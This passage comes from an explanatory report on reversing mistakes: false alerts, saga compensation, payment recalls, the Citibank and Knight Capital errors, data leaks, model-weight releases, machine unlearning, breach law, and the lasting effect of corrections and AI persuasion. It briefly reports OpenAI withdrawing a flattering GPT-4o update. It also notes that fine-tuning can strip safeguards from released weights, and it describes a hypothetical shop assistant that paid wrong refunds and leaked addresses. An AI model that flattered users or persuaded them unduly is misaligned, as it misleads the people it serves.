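| 8:05 | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill by playing a recording to staff. It includes the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". |
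| 8:07 | An officer sends a real alert. |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter. |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts it, later explaining the delay by a forgotten Twitter password. |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems. |
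| 8:30 | The agency calls the federal emergency agency, which agrees on the type of message to use. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert systems. |

The cancellation at 8:12 had the same limits as a rollback. It instructed equipment to stop repeating the alert, but it did not remove the alert from phones that had already displayed it or send an all-clear. According to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018), it could help only people whose phones the alert had not yet reached, such as hikers out of range or passengers getting off a plane. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the FCC that the four national mobile networks had received and transmitted the alert within seconds, which left little to stop by 8:12.

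The agency recognised its mistake within two minutes but took another 36 to correct the alert over the systems that had carried it. According to Wiley, the delay happened because the agency had never planned for a false alert and had no standard procedure for correcting one. It has since written a correction template. McGinnis recommended that agencies always correct a false alert over the same systems that sent it, since many people who receive an alert on their phone will not be following the agency on Twitter.

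A holding period would have been a poor safeguard here. It would have delayed a genuine warning when minutes mattered, and it might not have exposed the error, because the staff first learned that a real alert had gone out when it sounded on the officer's phone. Approval by a second person would have been better, because the other officers had understood that it was a drill. The officer later wrote that the threat had seemed real, though investigators could not interview the officer to test this. The software asked for confirmation, but it used the same question for tests and real alerts, and a person who believed the missile was real would have answered yes anyway.

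Even a prompt correction would not have put things back as they were. In another FCC testimony, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) warned that the false alert had damaged the credibility of emergency messages, which is dangerous when the next threat is real.

### Correcting the shop's emails

Suppose 260 of the shop's 300 emails correctly confirm orders and the other 40 give the wrong warranty terms. The 260 need no correction as long as the shop keeps the orders. If the shop restored the snapshot instead, those 260 customers would, like Ann, have confirmations for orders no longer in its database.

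The shop also has to avoid confirming the 260 orders twice. The new version may have recorded each confirmation in a field that the old version doesn't read. Once a script has converted the orders, the old version could treat them as new and send every confirmation again. An idempotency key based on the order number would prevent this if both versions use the same key.

To correct the 40 wrong emails, the shop needs to know what it sent and to whom. If it kept the texts in an outbox, it can search them for the warranty terms and write only to the customers concerned. Otherwise it may have to write to all 300 and worry 260 people whose emails were accurate. It should email the correction as soon as it has checked the right terms, and say which statement was wrong. Customers may not believe the correction, and some may already have bought something because of the warranty. The shop could offer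 those buyers a free return or honour the terms it quoted.

The original emails will stay in the customers' inboxes. If the shop sends each correction as a reply to the original, many mail programs will show the two together, so a customer who looks up the warranty a year later is less likely to find only the incorrect email.

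## Payments, trades and other executed transactions

A wrong refund is in one way easier to repair than a wrong email. If a customer returns £40, the shop's balance is restored, but nobody can return a message they have read. However, the customer has to agree to return the money, and asking costs money. Repairs inside a single database don't need anyone's agreement, and in the 1980s researchers worked out how a program could make them automatically.

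### Sagas

An ordinary database transaction locks the records it is changing until it finishes, so one that runs for an hour can delay many shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, called a saga. Each step commits as soon as it is done, so other programs can use its records straight away. But the developer has to write a compensating transaction for each step (C1 for T1, and so on) that cancels what the step did.

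If the saga fails partway, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. It guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, which is the complete saga
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j from 0 to n − 1

When step j + 1 fails, the database rolls that step back, so it does not appear in the sequence. The compensations are for the j steps that had already committed. If j is 0, the first step failed and there is nothing to compensate.

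The standard example of compensation is an airline reservation. Suppose a travel agency's saga reserves a seat on a flight (T1), books a hotel room (T2) and charges the customer's card (T3). T1 raises the flight's reservation count from 60 to 61. While the agency waits for the hotel, two other people reserve seats, which brings the count to 63. The hotel then turns out to be full, so the saga runs C1 to compensate for T1. If C1 restored the count to 60, it would erase the other two people's reservations. It has to subtract one instead, which leaves 62, the count the airline would have had if this customer had never booked.

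The guarantee still holds when a step fails, but only if every compensation eventually succeeds. The system therefore has to keep retrying a failed compensation or hand it to a person. Because the same compensation may run several times, it has to be idempotent.

### Where compensation falls short

*How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, by Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, describes a current version of the idea in a service that runs multi-step programs. In their example, a program moves money between two banks by debiting an account at Bank A, crediting one at Bank B, and emailing both account holders. If the credit fails, the program pays the same sum back into the account at Bank A as a new transaction.

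Suppose both payments succeed and the email step fails. The program works backwards, so it first tries to take the money out of the account at Bank B, but the account holder may have already spent it. Workflows retries the compensation and, if it keeps failing, gives up and skips the remaining ones. Skipping them happens to help here, because the account at A stays debited and the one at B stays credited, which amounts to a completed transfer. If the program had continued, it would have repaid the account at A without recovering the money from B, and somebody would have had to cover the difference.

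Giving up does more harm in an order that reserves stock, charges a card and books a delivery. If the delivery booking fails and then the card refund keeps failing, the stock also stays reserved, even though the order won't be sent. For comparison, Kavitha and colleagues show hand-written code that alerts a member of staff to the failed compensation and goes on to the next one. That would release the stock, but it would be the costly choice in the bank transfer. A developer has to choose between giving up and going on for each saga, and probably won't have thought about it until a compensation fails.

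Unlike a single database, an outside service can complete a step that the program records as failed. For example, a payment provider may charge a card and then lose its connection before confirming the charge. Workflows therefore also runs the compensation for the failed step, if the developer has written one, and the compensation has to work without any record of the step's result. The bank example uses one idempotency key for each payment and a different one for its reversal.

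Even a compensation that works can leave some effects in place. Each step commits immediately, so other people can see it and act on it before it is reversed. If the travel agency briefly held the last seat on the flight, the airline may have turned away a traveller who then bought a train ticket. C1 frees the seat, but the plane may leave with it empty. A hotel may also keep a cancellation fee. Putting the steps that are hardest to undo last can partly reduce this problem, which is why the agency charges the card only after it has the seat and the room.

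A saga would not have reversed the shop's refunds automatically, because it compensates only when a step fails, and all 50 of the assistant's refunds went through without an error. The shop could still use compensations that its developers had written in advance, but a person would have to notice the mistake and decide which refunds to reverse.

### When a payment becomes final

After instructing a bank to make a transfer, the sender may be able to cancel it for a short time. Under New York's rules, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the sender can cancel before a bank accepts the instruction if the cancellation arrives early enough for the bank to act on it. Once the bank has accepted, the sender needs its agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation without it.

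Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, agreement alone is not enough to cancel it. The payment must also have been unauthorised, or the sender must have mistakenly paid twice, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid too much. If the payment is cancelled, the recipient's bank may reclaim the money from its customer, as far as the general law on mistaken payments allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the sender pays the bank's losses and legal fees, whether or not the cancellation succeeds.

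The sender of an instant transfer has almost no time to cancel it. The regulations for FedNow, the US Federal Reserve Banks' instant payment system, require the recipient's bank to credit its customer immediately after accepting a payment (eCFR, *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service*, 2022). If that bank has reason to suspect fraud, it can ask for more time before it accepts. The Federal Reserve's payment to the bank is "final and irrevocable when made".

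A recipient may have to return the money even after a payment is final. The same rules preserve the Federal Reserve Banks' right to sue for the return of a mistaken payment. They also leave consumers' refund rights in place. If a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, their bank may have to refund it even though it cannot get the money back through FedNow. The refund doesn't reverse the original payment, so the bank bears the loss unless it can recover the money some other way.

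In the European Union, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings. Getting the money back takes much longer, and the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) distinguishes two procedures for doing so.

| | Recall | Request for recall by the originator |
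|---|---|---|
| Reasons | duplicate, technical error or fraud | wrong account number, wrong amount, or no stated reason |
| Deadline for asking | 10 banking business days, or 13 months for fraud | 13 months |
| Who can agree | the recipient, or their bank where the law or a contract allows | the recipient |
| Deadline for an answer | 15 banking business days | 15 banking business days |

The two deadlines for a duplicate payment add up to about five weeks. If the recipient doesn't answer, their bank has to report a refusal. If the money comes back, the recipient's bank may deduct a fee, which can include any loss from converting currencies.

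Card payments can be reversed for longer. A shop gets approval for a card payment within seconds but receives the money later, and the customer can often dispute the charge for months. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer takes the money back from the shop. A shop generally has no similar way to recover a refund it sent to the wrong person.

On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, finality is probabilistic. Each block that the network adds after a payment makes it less likely that another version of the record will replace the one containing the payment. No bank or operator has the authority to cancel the payment. A court may order the recipient to return the money, but somebody has to identify the recipient first.

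### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay lenders $7.8 million in interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. By mistake, it also sent them $894 million of its own money, repaying the whole loan three years early. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how this happened.

Citibank's loan software had no convenient way to pay the interest alone. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the loan, and divert the principal to an internal account. This required them to set three fields, but they set only one. Three people approved the payment, all wrongly believing that one field was enough. Before the payment went out, the software warned that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount. The employee who saw the warning was expecting to send the interest,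 so he clicked "yes".

He found the error the next morning during a routine check of the previous day's payments. Citibank began sending recall notices that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten managers, acting for another 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million.

The lenders had a strong reason to refuse to return the money. Revlon was in such difficulty that its debt traded at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and they had just been repaid in full. A lender who returned $10 million would get back a claim worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million.

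Citibank sued within days, and the trial court barred the managers from moving the money while the case went on. New York law usually requires people to return a mistaken payment, unless they have changed their position so much in reliance on it that repayment would be unjust. Creditors may also keep a mistaken payment of money they are owed if they did not know of the mistake. In February 2021 the trial court applied this exception and let the lenders keep the money. The appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

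The ruling did not by itself return the money. In December 2022, 28 months after the error, all ten managers agreed to pay, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* adds that the judge allowed 60 days to reopen the case if the settlement fell through.

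Citibank recovered less than half of the principal by asking for it, and had to sue to get agreement on the return of the rest. Even if all the money comes back, being without $500 million for 28 months costs more than $11 million at an interest rate of only 1% a year, before lawyers' fees.

Within a day, Citibank knew to the cent what it had paid each lender, but it could not use those records to take the money back. The court orders that froze the money probably mattered more than the records. Without the orders, the managers could have passed the money on, and they might no longer have had it when Citibank won its appeal.

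### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading firm that buys shares by mistake has more freedom than Citibank had, because it can sell them without the previous owner's consent. But it has to sell at the market price, which the mistaken purchase may have moved.

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in this way on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

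The fault was in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. Without that count, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

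From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight, and no colleague checked the work. The scheme opened on 1 August, and orders with the flag began to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent orders to the market continuously.

Knight's server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. At the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in other companies.

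While Knight's staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This rollback made things worse. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more of them triggered the same fault. As with the shop's £2,499 price, the old code accepted new data without raising an error and gave it the old meaning. The SEC does not say how much the rollback added to the loss.

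Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no clear instructions for when to do that. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

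Exchanges can cancel trades, which comes closer to a true undo than anything Citibank had. City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the New York exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose as high as $14.76. The exchange cancelled trades in it at $4.68 or above and let those at lower prices stand, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

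A cut-off like this is somewhat arbitrary, but cancelling every trade would also have been unfair. It would have passed part of Knight's loss on to the other parties, who might already have spent the proceeds or resold the shares. CMS's *SEC* (2012) reports that Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair at the time, defended fixed rules by saying that they gave the market certainty.

Knight could only offset the remaining trades, by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Its loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the charges.

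Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, those trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got a worse price than they would have otherwise, and some got a better one. Identifying them all and working out how much each had lost or gained would have required estimating what every price would have been without Knight's trades.

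### What the shop's refunds cost

The shop's sums are much smaller, but like Citibank, it has to ask for the money back. Suppose its 50 refunds were for £40 each, £2,000 in all. On checking, it finds that 15 were correct, five should have been for £50, and the other 30 went to customers who were not entitled to a refund.

The five underpayments are easy to repair, because the shop can send each customer the £10 it still owes them without anyone's permission.

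Suppose the shop paid the 30 mistaken refunds, worth £1,200, by bank transfer and can use a recall procedure like the European one. It expects 60% of customers to agree to return the money. Each request costs £5 in staff time, and each successful recall costs a further £5 fee.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds that 12 customers keep (12 × £40) | £480 |
| Fees on the 18 successful recalls (18 × £5) | £90 |
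| Staff time for 30 requests (30 × £5) | £150 |
| Total loss | £720 |

The shop is £480 better off than if it had let all 30 customers keep the money, but it still loses 60% of what it paid out by mistake. More generally, if A is the amount of a refund, p the chance that the customer agrees, f the fee and c the cost of asking, the expected gain from a request is

p(A − f) − c.

With these figures, that is 0.6 × (£40 − £5) − £5, or £16 for each request. It falls to zero when the refund is about £13.33, so the shop should write off anything smaller. The threshold rises if fewer customers agree. At 20%, recalling a £30 refund would no longer be worth the cost.

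The calculation leaves out how customers feel about being asked to return the money. The assistant will have told some of them that the shop had approved their refund. If five of the 30 take offence and shop elsewhere, and each would have brought in £100 of profit, the shop loses £500 of future profit to save £480. It might do better to ask politely for the larger refunds back and let customers keep the rest.

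As with the confirmation emails, the shop should first make sure the restored assistant has access to a record of what the withdrawn version did. Otherwise, it could refund the 15 customers with correct refunds a second time.

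## Information that has leaked

A stranger who has read someone's address cannot return it the way a customer can return a mistaken refund. The shop can delete its own copy to prevent further copying, but this does not remove copies that already exist.

Once an outsider has read leaked information, exact restoration is impossible. The leak is therefore irreversible unless some compensation would be adequate, and that varies greatly with what leaked.

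### Following one leaked file

Suppose one of the shop's developers accidentally adds a file to the company's code repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The file contains the password to the customer database and, as test data, the name and address of a customer called Carol. Deleting the file from the latest version of the code leaves it in the earlier versions, which the repository keeps. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains how to rewrite those versions and covers the first four places in this table.

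| Where the file is | What deletion can reach |
|---|---|
| The repository's history | The shop can rewrite it. |
| Cached pages and old change proposals on GitHub | An administrator can purge them if the shop asks. |
| Forks, which are copies under other accounts | The file stays until each fork's owner removes it. |
| Clones, which are copies on people's own computers | Each person has to clean or discard their clone. |
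| The shop's snapshots | The shop can delete them, or remove the file again after every restore. |
| A public web archive | Only the archive's operator can remove the page. |
| A reader's memory | Nothing. |

The file also returns to the repository if a colleague with an old clone downloads the cleaned history and then uploads their own work in the usual way.

Deleting a leaked file from a repository's history can draw attention to it. Each version in a repository has an identifier computed from its contents and its history, so rewriting the history changes every identifier from the leak onward. GitHub warns that someone with an old clone can notice where the two histories diverge and quickly find the removed file. The rewrite may also break tools that rely on the old identifiers and cause other developers to lose some of their work.

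### Secrets that can be replaced

GitHub recommends revoking or replacing the password first, and says this may be enough. A new password makes every copy of the old one useless at once, so the shop doesn't have to find them all, which it probably couldn't do.

Replacing the password does not undo what an intruder already did with it. If someone used it to download the customer database, the shop has a second, larger leak. The shop therefore has to check who connected to the database between the leak and the password change.

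Carol cannot replace her address in this way. She could move house, but that is hardly a reasonable remedy for a shop's mistake. Some information is easier to replace than an address but harder than a password. A bank can issue a new card within days, and changing a phone number is possible but tedious. Nobody can replace a date of birth or a medical history, and a diagnosis that leaks today could still embarrass someone or lose them a job in 20 years.

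The harm also depends on who reads the information. Delivery drivers see thousands of addresses and do nothing harmful with them, but when someone is hiding from a violent former partner, a single reader may be enough to cause harm that can't be undone.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a leak in which some ChatGPT users saw other people's data. The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch user information from a cache. The servers kept a shared pool of connections to the cache and reused each one for many requests. With two invented users, the fault worked like this:

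1. The server asks the cache for Ann's data.
2. Something cancels the request before the server has read the reply.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Ann's data still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection to ask for Ben's data, and receives Ann's.

Usually this caused an error, and the user had to try again. But sometimes the leftover data was the type the server expected, so the server showed Ann's data to Ben. As with the shop's £2,499 order, nothing raised an error.

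At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI also found that the bug may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

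OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their payment data seen by someone else, but it gave no count. To see another person's data, a subscriber had to open a confirmation email sent to them by mistake, or visit the subscription management page during those nine hours.

Reversing the 1 a.m. change would have made the fault rarer but not removed it, because the bug was in the library. OpenAI could not rule out that a few emails had gone to the wrong people before that day. It took ChatGPT offline, patched the bug, and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it. It then compared several sources of data to work out which users to notify, and restored all but a few hours of users' chat histories.

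OpenAI said it was confident that there was no ongoing risk to users' data. That may well have been true of the data on its own servers, but the misdirected emails were in other people's inboxes, and OpenAI's account does not mention asking the recipients to delete them. A worried subscriber could get a new card, but that would not change their name and address or undo whatever a stranger had learned from the title of a private conversation.

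### Model weights that anyone can download

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with published weights, says that "once released, they cannot be recalled". Users can also bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

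Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. One copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is labelled as a re-upload of files that Microsoft took down. It lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute the files.

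The case is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of any harm, since a missed test does not mean that the model was dangerous. It also suggests that a canary release of weights offers little protection, because if a developer gave them to 5% of its users, any one of those users could pass the files on to everybody else. The developer would learn more safely by first running the model on its own servers, where it can still roll back.

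### Information absorbed in training

A language model can memorise parts of the documents it is trained on. Suppose the shop trains its next assistant on saved customer conversations, including those that contain the 12 leaked addresses. Training adjusts the model's weights in response to each conversation, and deleting the conversations later does not reverse those adjustments. The assistant may still be able to repeat an address.

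Rollback is unusually effective in this case. If the shop has an earlier version that never trained on those conversations, restoring it removes the addresses from the running model completely. The shop would still have to delete the newer weights, and it would lose everything useful the newer version had learned. Machine unlearning tries to avoid this loss by removing only the unwanted information.

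The strictest standard is exact unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training involves chance, so two runs rarely produce identical weights. Unlearning is therefore exact if it produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. Retraining itself meets this standard, but *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes it as prohibitively expensive for modern language models.

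Most practical methods therefore adjust the existing weights. Many of them look for weights that make the following sum small:

J = λ₁F + λ₂R + γΩ

F penalizes the model for still showing the unwanted information, R is its error on the data it should keep, and Ω measures how far the weights have moved from the originals. The developer chooses λ₁, λ₂ and γ to set how much each term counts. The model loses other abilities if F counts too much and keeps the unwanted information if F counts too little.

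Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, show how hard it is to remove facts from a model without damaging its general ability. They used the TOFU benchmark, in which a model learns facts about invented authors and an unlearning method then tries to remove some of them. The method passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between the resulting model and one that never learned those facts. The simplest method, which increases the model's error on the unwanted facts, reduced the general ability of all three models to zero and still failed the test. Of the seven methods compared, only UNLEARN passed, and it kept most of each model's ability. Lizzo and Heck developed UNLEARN themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

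They then asked about the same facts in other languages. After UNLEARN removed the facts in English, one model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Removing the facts in Hindi did not consistently remove them in the other languages. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the Hindi examples they checked.

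A failed test means the model still differs measurably from one that never learned the facts, but it doesn't prove that someone could extract a particular fact. Lizzo and Heck also caution that they mainly studied one method, and that models may store real personal information from their original training differently from invented facts added later. Still, their result shows that passing in one language is poor evidence that the information is gone. They also cite two 2025 studies of models that handle both images and text as evidence that deliberate attacks can recover information after a model has passed gentler tests.

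Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from research published up to August 2026. Recovery tests often show that an apparently successful removal failed, although some of these tests also raise false alarms. Many systems only block certain answers and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the information may still be recoverable.

Cleaning the weights may not be enough either. An AI system can also hold the same address in a search index, a cache or an agent's saved memory. A copy that was disconnected during the clean-up can later restore the address, much as an old clone does on GitHub. Xu and colleagues examined nine studies for evidence of thorough removal. Two partly tested whether removal had reached every place that held the information, and three partly tested whether it lasted through later changes. None fully tested either one.

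*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, lists guarantees of forgetting as an unsolved problem. For the shop, removing the addresses from the conversations before training would be far cheaper and more reliable than trying to remove them from the weights afterwards.

### What the law requires after a leak

Many countries require organisations to report leaks of personal data. According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An organisation's duties after a breach depend on the risk to the people concerned.

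Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the organisation to report a breach to its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The report has to describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences, and what the organisation is doing about them. Details that aren't yet available can follow later. The organisation must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

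If the risk is high, Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, also requires the organisation to tell the people affected, in clear and plain language. It need not do this if encryption made the leaked data unreadable to outsiders, or if it has since acted to make the high risk unlikely to materialise, as promptly changing passwords might. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

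The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for notifying the regulator to 96 hours and requiring reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that negotiations could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its own.

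All 50 US states have notification laws too, though IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that they define personal information rather narrowly. They commonly define it as a name combined with something like a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or the details needed to access a bank account, according to the National Law Review. Only 20 of the states set a deadline in days for telling consumers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026). California joined them in January 2026 with a 30-day limit, which a company may exceed to accommodate police work or to determine the extent of the breach, as Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains.

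Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for failing to notify it of the ChatGPT leak and partly for other reasons, such as the legal basis for training its models. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, reports that the court ruled only that the case belonged to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had since acquired a recognised base in Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the breach to the Italian authority, so that question is still open three years after the leak.

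Notification is a form of compensation that gives the affected person a chance to limit the harm, though whoever read the leaked information still knows it. Someone who learns that their card number has leaked may prevent nearly all the damage by replacing the card before anyone uses it, but someone who learns that their diagnosis has leaked can do much less. Notices also become less useful with time, and 30 days is long enough for a thief to have used the card.

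### The shop's 12 addresses

The shop's assistant showed 12 customers' addresses to other customers. A US state probably wouldn't require a notice for a name and address alone. The GDPR covers any personal data, as does the UK's version of it. If the shop learned of the leak at 10:40 on Monday and can't rule out a risk, it should report the leak to the regulator by 10:40 on Thursday.

The shop's first task is to save a secure record of which customer saw whose address. Erasing the addresses from the chat transcripts before then might destroy the only evidence of whom to contact. Once the record is safe, the shop can remove the addresses from its caches and from any transcripts that the wrong customers can reopen.

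Unlike a company whose data leaked onto the public web, the shop knows who the readers were and can ask them to delete any screenshots, though it can't check whether they did. The request may also alert someone who never noticed the address, so it should not repeat the address or say whose it was.

Most of the 12 customers will probably come to no harm, but one might be in hiding, and the shop couldn't tell that from its records. The GDPR requires individual notices only when the risk is high, but with so few people to contact, the shop has little reason not to tell them all. It should tell each customer when the disclosure happened and whether the stranger also saw their name.

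A customer who is in hiding will want to know who saw their address. If the shop names that person, it discloses a second person's data. It could instead ask whether the customer fears anyone in particular and check that name against its record. If the name matches, the customer may have to move, and the shop probably cannot compensate them adequately.

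## Beliefs and habits that users keep after a system is withdrawn

The shop cannot make the strangers who saw other customers' addresses forget what they saw. The false beliefs of customers who got the wrong warranty terms should be easier to correct, because the shop can tell them the right terms. Corrections usually help, but people who accept one may still reason from the original statement.

### The continued influence effect

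People can keep relying on information after it has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The best-known demonstration is a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which participants read short reports about an invented warehouse fire. An early report suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids in a closet, and a later report withdrew the claim. When asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, participants still relied on the flammable liquids in their answers, even though they acknowledged the correction.

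Researchers usually compare three groups in such experiments: people who read the false cause and then the correction, people who read only the false cause, and people who never hear of it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that the first group typically relies on the false cause less than the second, but often more than the third. A correction is therefore a form of compensation that adds a second statement to the reader's memory and leaves the first one there.

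*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares two main explanations for why people keep relying on false information after it has been corrected. One is that they remember the false statement but not its correction. The other is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction can leave a gap in it. For example, if a correction rules out the stated cause of a fire without giving another, people fill the gap with the cause they already know.

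The 1994 results favour the mental model. The flammable liquids kept influencing participants when the liquids explained the fire, but not when participants had only come across them in passing. Suggesting another plausible cause reduced the effect more than just denying the false one. Correcting the statement immediately worked no better than correcting it later, although the delay was only a few reports.

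*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much influence misinformation keeps after a correction. The average correlation was −0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the influence completely. This is small and only just distinguishable from zero (p = 0.045). The corrected falsehood accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation).

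Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are more successful if they are coherent, fit the audience's view of the world and come from whoever made the false statement. They are less successful if the falsehood came from a credible source, if people heard it several times, or if time passed before the correction.

The evidence is less settled for some kinds of claim. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracin concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science had failed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In their *Reply* (2025), Chan and Albarracin explain that their analysis had combined several kinds of study, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as debunking. False accusations against a person may be easier to correct than false claims about what caused an event. In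 *Did he or didn't he?*, a retracted accusation continued to influence people's impressions slightly in one experiment and not at all in two others.

### How long a conversation with an AI keeps its effect

Participants in a psychology experiment about a warehouse fire have no personal stake in the fire, and they usually answer the questions within the hour. Studies of AI persuasion use topics that people care about, and several have tested the same people again weeks or months later.

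Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale. The researchers tested participants again after ten days and after two months, and the reduction had not changed significantly.

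These figures come from the original article, whose data contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the published data. The corrected data from Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in September 2026, cover 2,044 people with complete answers and still show a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding therefore looks sound, though only the first experiment, with 748 people in the corrected data, included the later tests.

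Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with an AI instructed to persuade them. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, 2025) retested 3,412 people five weeks after a chatbot or a video of a human advocate had argued for immigration. Both effects were still detectable, and the researchers found no detectable difference between them.

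Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and retested 2,782 people five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at the retest. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

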